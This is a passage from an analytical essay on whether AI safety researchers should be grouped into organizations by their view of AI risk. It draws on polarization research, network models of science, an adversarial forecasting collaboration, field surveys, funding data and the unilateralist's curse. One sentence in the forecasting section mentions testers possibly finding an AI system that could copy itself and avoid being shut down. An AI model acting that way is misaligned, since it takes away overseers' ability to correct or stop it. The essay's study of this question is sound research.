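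People can become more extreme together even if each of them handles evidence correctly. Suppose four researchers start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence. Two of the pieces multiply the odds by four, which raises the estimates of the researchers who found them to 50%. The other two divide the odds by four, which lowers their finders' estimates to about 6%. The four pieces cancel out, so anyone who knew all of them would still say 20%. The researchers then join two organizations, where colleagues share everything they know.

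| Arrangement | Estimate in one organization | Estimate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by view | 80% | 1.5% |
| Mixed | 20% | 20% |

The two pessimists in the sorted field have each learned something new from a colleague, and an estimate of 80% would be right if they had met by chance. But the organization hired both of them for their pessimism, so they should expect the evidence on the other side to be elsewhere. Few people are likely to fully correct for this.

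Everyone in the mixed field ends up with the same estimate, which is the outcome that advocates of segregation warn about. In this case the estimate is correct, and the four researchers could still work on different things.

Departures can strengthen the effect. Sunstein (2019) observes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that members who dislike the direction a group is taking may leave it. If fifteen people in an organization put the risk at 50% and the other five put it at 5%, the average estimate is 38.75%. If the five leave, the average rises to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

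This drift isn't inevitable. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups convened by the political scientist James Fishkin don't systematically polarize, and attributes this to the setting, in which participants get prepared materials on each issue. A like-minded organization could similarly have its staff read the best case against its own view, though they might read it mainly to find mistakes.

### Choosing a pilot

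If disagreement inside a group is useful, groups that have it should make better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) by asking groups of three students in Munich to choose a pilot for an airline.

Each of the four candidates had ten attributes. Candidate C had seven good ones and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But the experimenters showed each student only six attributes per candidate, chosen so that C looked worse than the others. All three students knew every strength of A, B and D, while the weaknesses of those candidates and most of C's strengths were divided among the students. A group could work out that C was best only if its members pooled their information.

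The experimenters asked each student which candidate they preferred and then formed the groups. They told every group that its members held different information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Preferences before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagree, and nobody prefers C | 46 | 26% |
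| They disagree, and one prefers C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the information, while groups whose members agreed averaged 15 minutes and brought up 54%. In one like-minded group, nobody mentioned any facts about the candidates. The members compared preferences, found that they matched, and ended the discussion. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

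These figures allow a rough comparison of sorted and mixed fields. Suppose nine people are choosing a pilot, and three prefer A, three B and three D. Sorting them by preference gives three like-minded groups, each with a 7% chance of choosing C, the right answer. Mixing them gives three groups whose members disagree, each with a 26% chance. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one chooses C is about 20% in the sorted field and 60% in the mixed one. The sorted groups differ more from one another, but only in which wrong answer they prefer.

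It is less certain that dissent helps when nobody favors the right answer, since the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented this kind of experiment, found no such benefit in 1985. Their groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time when members had information pointing to different candidates and 24% of the time when it all pointed to the same one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment did a poor job of creating disagreement.

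All the like-minded groups in the Munich experiment also started out wrong, so it didn't measure how much a group loses by agreeing on the right answer. The students had all the information they needed between them, while organizations working on alignment often lack the decisive facts altogether, and discussion won't supply them. The experiment is most relevant when colleagues each know something the others don't, such as how a technique failed in their last project.

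### Critics in other organizations

One reply is that an organization doesn't need to employ its critics, because Longino's conditions apply to a community. A field of internally like-minded organizations could meet them if the organizations read and criticized each other's work. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, so two people who disagree can divide the work, each making the case for their own side. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that values that push a researcher toward a predetermined conclusion can make the group's results more reliable, even though they distort that researcher's own thinking.

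Outside critics may be better at finding fatal flaws in work than at improving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts Karl Popper, who thought the function of criticism was to eliminate false theories, with John Stuart Mill, who thought it could improve them. A rival organization has good reason to look for a fatal flaw in a published result. But improving an approach usually means catching mistakes before the work is finished, when outsiders seldom see it.

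Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor have modeled how much bias a community can afford. Their researchers face the same choice between two methods as Zollman's, and they always accept their own results but sometimes reject other people's. Each researcher works out how probable a colleague's result was, given what they already believed. If that probability is λ, they accept the result with probability

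λ^t

where t measures their intolerance. At t = 0 they accept everything. If they thought a result had a 5% chance of occurring, they accept it about 22% of the time at t = 0.5 and 5% of the time at t = 1.

Raising t made groups more likely to settle on the better method, for much the same reason that limiting communication did in Zollman's model. Like limiting communication, it helped little on easy problems and always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically.

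Gabriel and O'Connor then tried a stronger bias, in which researchers discard any result whose probability falls below a threshold. Some groups never agreed, because people who believed in the worse method found evidence for the better one so improbable that they discarded all of it. With a strict threshold, fewer people ended up with true beliefs than with no bias. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which some bias helps a group learn but too much prevents it.

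The most important factor in these models is whether people on opposite sides keep some influence over each other, however slight. When bias is moderate, people occasionally accept an unwelcome result, and this eventually leads the two sides to agree. But that can take a long time, and early on a moderately biased group may look just as divided as a strongly biased one.

It would also be hard to know how biased a field is. At the London School of Economics, Zollman described a model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who communicates with whom can make an excellent community abysmal. Deliberately sorting a field by belief would be a fairly large change of that kind.

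### Distrust between organizations

The simulated researchers in Gabriel and O'Connor's model treat a surprising result the same way whatever its source. Real researchers take the source into account, and the long dispute over Lyme disease shows how this can divide a field. The rheumatologist Allen Steere first identified the disease in the 1970s. Ticks transmit it, and antibiotics usually cure it. Since the 1990s, doctors have argued about patients who stay ill after treatment. Some doctors believe that the infection persists and prescribe long courses of antibiotics. Most, including Steere, blame other illnesses or damage from the earlier infection, and they cite controlled trials in which the long courses didn't help.

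Both sides treat Lyme patients, read the same articles, and mostly seem to want their patients to get better. But many doctors in the majority consider the others quacks, and the minority suspects that the majority serves industry interests. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall asked whether such distrust could keep a community divided even if everyone in it was honest and competent.

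They again used the choice between two methods, and let everyone see everyone else's results. Each researcher trusts a colleague less the further apart their beliefs are. If d is the distance between two people's beliefs and m measures how quickly distance breeds mistrust, the rule for learning from a colleague works out as

new belief = old belief + (1 − dm) × (belief with full trust − old belief)

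Once dm reaches 1, the researcher ignores the colleague completely.

Suppose that m is 2 and that a new method succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. A believer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the 60% rate. In each of two rounds, the believer tests the method ten times and gets seven successes. A skeptic only reads about these results.

| Skeptic's starting belief | After one round | After two rounds | After two rounds with full trust |
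|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The first skeptic ends up just above 0.50, which is enough to start testing the new method and learning from it directly. The second never rises above 0.50. Good evidence moves the believer to 0.88 after only one round, which is so far from the skeptic's own view that the skeptic no longer finds the believer credible and stops listening.

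O'Connor and Weatherall ran this model with communities of 2 to 20 people. Across all their settings, half of the runs ended in permanent division, 40% ended with everyone right, and 10% ended with everyone wrong. They warn against reading much into those percentages, which depend on the settings they chose. More generally, greater mistrust left more people with the false belief. At m = 1, where nobody ignores anyone completely, communities always agreed in the end but took two or three times as long as with full trust. Outcomes were worse if researchers treated evidence from people they distrusted as a reason to believe the opposite.

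This matters for claim C, that people who differ should work in separate organizations, because nobody in the model withholds anything. Two AI safety organizations could publish every result and still learn almost nothing from each other. If grouping people by their view of the risk made them discount the other side's work, the field could end up with the mix of stubbornness and limited information that Zollman warned against.

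Lasting disagreement can keep more than one approach alive, and O'Connor and Weatherall allow that a temporary division could help a community test each theory properly. But in the permanently divided communities, the skeptics have gone back to the old method, which everyone already understands, and are ignoring evidence that the new one is better. They aren't exploring a neglected idea. Keeping both camps going doesn't help the community if neither can learn from what the other finds.

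Distrust may even reduce the variety of views in a field. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models researchers who work on several unrelated questions and trust each other according to how much they agree across all of them. Their beliefs on these questions become strongly correlated. In AI safety, the questions might be whether AI will be dangerous within ten years, whether interpretability will work, and whether government rules will help. Yes-or-no answers to these three questions can be combined in eight ways, and several of the combinations might suggest different research, but a field split into two factions could be left with only two of them.

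In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), O'Connor and Weatherall found that a wish to agree with one's neighbors could also produce stable factions, and they point out that the different causes call for almost completely different remedies. For Lyme disease, where the cause seems to be distrust, they suggested asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence. That wouldn't do much for people who privately accept the evidence but don't want to contradict their colleagues.

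Some distrust is sensible. The tobacco industry set up a research committee in 1954 that spread misleading results about smoking, and scientists were right to discount its work. AI companies have commercial reasons to publish reassuring findings, so outsiders have reason to be cautious regardless of anyone's estimate of the risk. Based on the models, distrust seems to become harmful when people judge whether someone is reliable by whether that person agrees with them, and an organization that hires by risk view more or less does this.

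### Eight weeks of argument

The case for segregation also rests on the claim that people who work side by side will come to agree too early. Using two models, Zollman (2012) found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* that more contact between people with different opinions can help them reach both agreement and the truth, but doesn't always.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides some direct evidence about AI risk. It describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were skeptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The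 other eleven were worried about AI, and included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover) by 2100.

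| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it's hard to say that they moved at all. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six attributed this to political and public reactions to AI risk, which were changing quickly after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything a skeptic had told them.

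Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed about what AI would be able to do, and both put the chance that it will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates for a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

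This disagreement reflected different habits of thought. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Few events that could happen soon would settle the matter. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would discover by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

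Weeks of organized argument barely moved these people, so a few dissenting colleagues probably won't bring an AI safety organization to early agreement about the risk. The worried participants didn't converge with each other either. Their estimates ran from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end.

Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. Exposure to the arguments may also matter, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. But this could equally be because worried people read more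 about it.

An eight-week project is a weak test of what happens over years in the same office. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, and nobody's salary or friendships depended on coming to agree. One finding suggests that lasting contact could have more effect. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for future events that would change participants' minds, and one of the most informative for each group was whether their own peers changed theirs. The participants met their opponents on video calls and kept their old peers, whereas someone who takes a job in a mixed organization gains new peers and may come to trust them.

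The participants also never had to choose a research program together. A mixed organization does, and its minority can lose every decision without changing its mind, like the outvoted jurors in Gerken's example. Members could then keep disagreeing for years while all doing the work the majority chose.

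## Are AI safety organizations in fact making different bets?

A minority that keeps losing such decisions can leave and start its own organization. AI safety now has dozens of organizations, so it should be possible to see whether they are making different bets or mostly the same ones. People in the field have long disagreed about which would be better.

### Palm trees, visionaries and portfolios

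Some of those who want more separation compare research groups to two species of palm on Lord Howe Island, off Australia. The species descend from a common ancestor whose pollen the wind spread widely. Palms on different soils came to flower at different times, which mostly stopped them from pollinating each other and let each group adapt to its own soil. Those who make this comparison argue that researchers who try to keep up with everyone else's ideas and jargon are like the ancestral palm. These researchers have less time for their own problem and drift toward whatever topic will interest the largest audience. The proponents of separation would prefer a field of small, close-knit groups linked by a few hubs. If one group finds a solution that everyone can check, it matters less that other groups spent years in echo chambers.

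A little mixing between groups can undo much of their specialization. Suppose two groups have different problems. Each month, both move their habits a tenth of the way toward the ones that would suit their own problem, then take a small share of their habits from the other group. If that share is 1%, they end up 83% as specialized as they would be in isolation, but if it is 10%, only 29%.

But the palms adapted to different soils, and two groups working on the same problem would have much less to specialize in. The analogy better supports keeping interpretability researchers out of policy meetings than sorting either the researchers or the policy staff by their views of the risk.

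Others worry that alignment researchers already work too separately for their efforts to "stack". If their efforts did stack, four times as many people could finish the job in about a quarter of the time. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's research program doesn't speed up Paul Christiano's, and talented newcomers tend to start new directions. People who make this complaint may still think this is a healthy way for a field to begin, but they worry that extra people won't save much time. If every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of work, pursuing ten at once would take as long as pursuing one.

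The usual reply is that nobody knows how long an approach will take, and some may succeed sooner than expected. The table shows how much this matters if the approaches succeed or fail independently.

| Time an approach needs | Average wait with one approach | Average wait for the first of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Equally likely to succeed at any moment, 30 years on average | 30 years | 3 years |
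| At least 20 years, then equally likely to succeed at any moment, with 10 more years on average | 30 years | 21 years |

The last row seems the most realistic. Trying more approaches helps, but each one still needs a minimum amount of time. Every approach in the table eventually works, though, while many real ones probably never will. If each of ten approaches has a 10% chance of working, trying all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one does. Whether or not researchers stack, this is a good argument for claim A, that the field should spread its effort.

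The complaint about stacking is also evidence against the idea that contact makes people converge. Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others each had their own vision, and they kept working on different things even after years of reading and answering each other on the same forums. But they may be unusually stubborn, and most of them didn't share an employer.

MATS, a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, tries to make different bets within one organization. It describes its research as a "diverse portfolio" that might prove useful in different scenarios. Its mentors have worked on interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, AI systems without goals of their own, and governance. MATS also expects progress on some of these projects to help with others, since better interpretability could make models easier to audit. Its approach follows claim A without claim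 C, that people who differ should work in separate organizations.

Some people object to adding more bets because AI companies are moving too fast for the field to keep inventing theories of alignment, as the Refine incubator encouraged people to do. They think researchers should instead develop the theories they have, apply several to the same AI system, and persuade companies to use them. On this view, the value of having several approaches comes more from layering them than from the chance that one succeeds, and a theory that no company uses is worth little. This is a reasonable position if dangerous systems are only a few years away. It also weakens the case for keeping research groups separate, because people who never talk are unlikely to produce methods that fit together.

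### Where the effort goes

Estimates of the field's size depend on who is included. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, spread over 68 organizations, and another 500 in governance. It also mentions an estimate of several thousand people that includes researchers at AI companies and universities. By Kitcher's arithmetic, a field of 600 is probably large enough to divide among several approaches, unless each one needs hundreds of people.

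Papers give a rough view of how the field divides itself. The table covers every AI safety paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from the last conference of 2026. A language model sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
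| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their failures | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other defenses around a model | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that mislead people | 34 | 1% |
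| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1% |
| Control | Getting safe work from a model that may be hostile | 9 | 0.4% |
| Eight other topics | | 197 | 8% |

The papers are spread unevenly across 17 topics. Two papers picked at random have a 16% chance of sharing a topic, about the same as if there were six topics of equal size. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

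Conferences give a distorted picture of the field, because much of its work appears only in blog posts, reports and preprints. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) includes these, and lists 22 pieces of work on control from one year. The review is also a rough guide, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a member of one research group complained that the group's entry listed works that don't exist.

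The review covers dozens of research agendas, so the field appears to be trying many approaches, but its effort is very uneven. The review lists 57 pieces of work on red-teaming and 44 on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. It lists five on AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, and two on building powerful AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Most AI companies have teams that work on adjusting a trained model's behavior, and the review counts over 500 people doing this work "in some sense". Some other agendas depend on one small group, and a section called the "graveyard" lists those that nobody seems to be pursuing.

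An uneven distribution of researchers isn't necessarily a mistake, because in Kitcher's model a method that is less likely to succeed should get fewer people, and sometimes nobody. But the number of papers on an approach probably reflects how easy it is to publish on as well as how promising it is. Anyone with access to a model can attack it and write up the result within weeks, while work on a theory of goal-directed systems may produce nothing publishable for years.

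Separate organizations may also influence these figures less than one might expect. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a clear link to a known AI safety organization or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The count misses some links, but most of the recent growth evidently comes from researchers elsewhere. How safety organizations sort their staff will have little effect on what those researchers study.

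### Many approaches or one?

Someone could look at the same list of topics and see a single bet. In *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett, neither of whom works on alignment, left most of this work off their list of direct attempts to align superintelligent AI. They later replaced their original title, which they thought unnecessarily provocative, and added that they weren't calling the situation a mistake.

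Several people who replied disagreed with the choice of which research to count. One asked why research on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other, should count when similar work on current models didn't. The commenter who counted a few hundred people agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability. This commenter thought that the Alignment Research Center, the small group at the top of Nguyen and Barnett's list, was doing some of the most promising work on such methods. But the commenter wrote that it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that the incremental work doesn't help.

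Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training will look like separate bets to someone who expects today's methods to carry over to far more capable models, but to someone who doesn't, the hundreds of people working on them are all making the same bet that those methods will carry over.

At least one approach is much more likely to work if the approaches don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten approaches each have a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. Now suppose all ten fail unless today's methods carry over, which has a 50% chance of happening. If the methods do carry over, each approach has an independent 40% chance of success. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 50%. An eleventh approach of the same kind would add almost nothing, while one with the same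 20% chance that didn't depend on today's methods would add about ten percentage points.

By this standard, how well the field has spread its bets depends less on the number of organizations or topics than on how many of them would still be useful if the most popular assumption turned out to be false.

### Two communities that rarely write together

The clearest separation by outlook is between people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, and some think talk of extinction distracts from these. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety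 or ethics. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations were between people in the same community, either safety or ethics. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the community labels at random.

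They also describe the links between the communities as fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths between them ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as in most fields. The boundary between the communities is less sharp than the 83% suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors on the map had published work that matched keywords from both.

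Still, this is probably the best evidence that people with different outlooks, working apart, do different work. An organization that tried to satisfy both communities might have neglected one community's concerns. But claim A is about rival approaches to the same problem, and bias and extinction are different problems. People who study different things also naturally write fewer papers together, so the map can't show whether separation caused the difference in their work or resulted from it.

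Roytburg and Miller think the gap is harmful because each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They see little about bias in major reports on AI safety and little about catastrophic risk in UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. They would like shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attacks and treat groups fairly at the same time. They did not measure whether people in the two communities read each other's work, though that would matter more than co-authorship in most of the models of learning.

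### Shared money, training and forums

Within AI safety, organizations with different names often depend on the same people for money. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Based on the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gave about 72% of what the listed funders donated in 2025. Its giving is growing quickly, but its share should fall to about 54% in 2026 because the other funders' giving is growing faster. These figures are rough and include some money twice.

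| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Work in Europe and Asia |
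| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |

The smaller funders seem to have different priorities, but they aren't fully independent. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he contributed to a newer fund, Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient Giving's decisions can therefore affect much of the field at once. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that 68% of the technical safety grants on record for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The grants on record total only $28 million, so they may not be typical of what Coefficient Giving funded that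 year.

A single funder can support different bets. Coefficient Giving could deliberately fund approaches it considers unlikely to succeed, as the ruler does in Kitcher's story. It is also inviting people to found new organizations. But applicants presumably try to guess what it wants, and if it underrates an approach, few other funders could provide the missing money.

Organizations also share staff and ideas. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes a field in which researchers, grantmakers and company employees often work in the same buildings, and sometimes live together or date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other funders. These ties make cooperation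 easy, but in Transformer's judgment they have also led research to cluster around a few topics.

Interpretability may be an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, one company's enthusiasm spread to formally separate organizations. But interpretability might instead be popular because many people independently find it promising. The enthusiasm also isn't universal, as Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work.

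Training programs also connect organizations. MATS, one such program, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other AI safety group. Google DeepMind led 42, but 107 had at least one author who worked there, which suggests that company researchers often help with work led elsewhere. A young researcher may train under a mentor at one organization, get a grant from a funder that supports several others, and then take a job at another.

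Many researchers also discuss their work on the same two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked people outside universities why they didn't publish through the usual academic channels, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The field can be cut off from other scientists while its members are in close contact with each other, but the case for segregation supports roughly the opposite arrangement.

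### Shared AI models

Organizations with no funders, staff or forums in common could still produce similar research if they used the same AI models to do it. Two organizations with opposite views of the risk might ask the same model which experiment to run next and get much the same answer. Some alignment researchers already plan to use current models to help align later ones. In April 2026 Anthropic published a post on "Automated Alignment Researchers" (reprinted in Fred Talks 2026).

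*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, from August 2026, simulates what such advice does to a research community. Each of 100 researchers has an approach made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, on an NK landscape like the ones described earlier. An AI tool can advise on only ten of these choices, such as how to analyze data. The researchers' own expertise covers 5, 10 or 15 of the choices, and they can test changes only to those.

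In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful contact. Otherwise, they either try their own change or consult the tool, depending on how heavily the community uses AI. They adopt the tool's advice only if it improves their approach, but consulting it uses up the round even if they reject the advice. The basic tool's advice to everyone is to copy the ten AI-related choices of the most successful researcher in the whole community.

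Whether this helps depends on how closely the two halves of the problem are connected. The simulation measures this as

ρ = links within each half / all links

where a link means that the value of one choice depends on another choice (or on itself). If ρ is 1, the halves are separate problems. At lower values, a method of analysis that works well for one researcher may fail for another who made different choices in the other half.

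Over 1,000 runs at each setting, the basic tool reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. When ρ was 0.8 or more, moderate use of the tool led communities to better approaches, even though it reduced variety. When ρ was 0.7 or less, the tool helped little at best, and heavy use made communities worse off. They settled too early on the current favorite and wasted rounds on advice that didn't fit their work.

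The tool nearly always looked good at first. Communities whose members had narrow expertise kept a small benefit, while those with broad expertise often ended up worse off than without the tool. This is slightly worrying for a field of capable researchers, who would see early progress and have no obvious reason to stop using it.

The simulation also tried two other kinds of tool.

| Advice from the tool | Halves mostly separate | Halves closely connected | Effect on variety |
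|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best researcher | Helps with moderate use | Little help, harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Copy a random researcher from the top tenth | Helps, even with heavy use if the halves are fully separate | Little help, harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Make the one change that would most improve your own approach | Helps, but less if the halves are fully separate | Helps | Holds steady or rises slightly with light use |

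Tailored advice worked best overall because researchers who had made different choices got different suggestions. It helped more when people spent their own time on choices the tool couldn't advise on.

In the simulation, researchers can copy only their own contacts, but the basic tool passes on the best approach from anywhere. AI safety organizations could therefore be kept strictly apart and still lose variety if they all used such a tool. A real AI model is different because it learns mostly from published text and lacks information about who is currently doing best. But if it generally favors certain methods, it could steer everyone who asks toward them.

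Organizations with different views might avoid some of this by telling the model their assumptions. If one says it expects today's methods to fail and another says it expects them to work, they should get different suggestions. That would be a modern version of claim B, that differences of belief are a good way to keep effort spread out. But it depends on the model giving advice that follows from an assumption even when the assumption is unusual.

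The simulation may also understate the danger. Its researchers can always tell whether advice has improved their approach, while people working on superintelligent AI often can't. In an additional test, random errors in the tailored tool did little damage, but random errors mislead different researchers in different ways. If every organization uses the same model, a blind spot in that model would mislead them all in the same direction, as Palmer's stain would have misled anyone who used it.

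Singer and Garzino Demo think that teams of varied AI agents would reduce the risk of such monocultures. That seems plausible if the agents reason differently, but ten copies of one model with different instructions may disagree about many things and still make the same serious mistake.

### Has sorting by risk view spread the bets?

A proper answer would compare what each organization's staff believe about the risk with what they work on. None of these surveys records both. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* comes closest, by labeling each agenda with the kind of case it is meant to handle. It labels safeguards "Average Case", which implies a fairly optimistic outlook. But people can work on safeguards for other reasons, including a belief that nothing better will be ready in time.

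It isn't clear how far organizations are sorted by their view of the risk. Anthropic employs people with quite different levels of worry, as Carlsmith's and Hubinger's comments suggest. Where outlooks do differ between organizations, much of the work still falls into the same few research areas. The popularity of those areas seems easier to explain by what researchers can study on current models, what companies need and what funders will pay for than by views of the risk.

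The strongest evidence for sorting is that some small groups with unusual views keep neglected approaches going. The clearest example is the Alignment Research Center, a separate organization whose research program few others would be likely to take up if the center closed. But its work doesn't seem to require believing that everything else will fail, since the commenter who praised it so highly also defended incremental research.

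Separation doesn't seem strictly necessary either. Nguyen and Barnett's short list of people working directly on superintelligent alignment also includes parts of Google DeepMind, a very large company where some researchers study agent foundations and debate while most employees work on something else.

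## Does the argument hold when a failed bet can harm everyone?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, and their mistakes can harm other people. In Kitcher's model, chemists who choose the wrong method only waste their effort. If a developer wrongly decides that its new system is safe, it may harm everyone who correctly judged that it wasn't.

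### The most optimistic party decides

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on its own judgment, the most optimistic party in effect decides for all of them, so one party's overestimate of its value is enough for a harmful step to be taken.

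In their model, N parties are considering a project whose true value is V. Each party's estimate is V plus an independent random error, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One party alone has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. With four parties, the chance that somebody does is 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

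Everyone in this model is unselfish, and their estimates are not too high on average. But AI companies hope to make money from what they build, so the real problem is probably worse.

A party can partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone. If only one company wants to go ahead, the others have presumably considered it and decided against it, which is evidence that the company is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four parties should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. This rule reduces the chance that at least one party launches the project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that at least one launches a project worth +1 is still about 94%. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often reason this way in practice.

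### Eight people and a risky project

Sorting people by their view of the risk adds bias to the model. Suppose a project's true value is again −1. Four optimists judge it to be worth 0 on average, and four pessimists judge it to be worth −2. Each person's estimate also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The eight people form two organizations of four, and each organization acts if its members' average estimate is above zero.

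Averaging four independent estimates halves the standard deviation, to 0.5. In the sorted field, the optimists' average is centered on zero, so their organization acts half the time. The pessimists' average is centered on −2, four standard deviations below zero, so theirs almost never acts. If each organization instead has two optimists and two pessimists, both averages are centered on −1, two standard deviations below zero, and each organization has a 2.3% chance of acting.

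| Arrangement | Chance that at least one organization acts |
|---|---|
| Sorted by view | 50% |
| Mixed | 4.5% |
| All eight average their estimates and decide together | 0.2% |

Mixing does well here partly because the two biases cancel. Suppose instead that the pessimists are right on average and the optimists' estimates are too high by 2. Mixed organizations then take on half of the optimists' error. Mixing still lowers the chance that at least one organization acts, from 98% in the sorted field to 75%, but that is no longer much protection.

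The errors also have to be independent. If all eight people rely on the same misleading test and so make the same error, the mixed figure in the original example rises from 4.5% to 16%.

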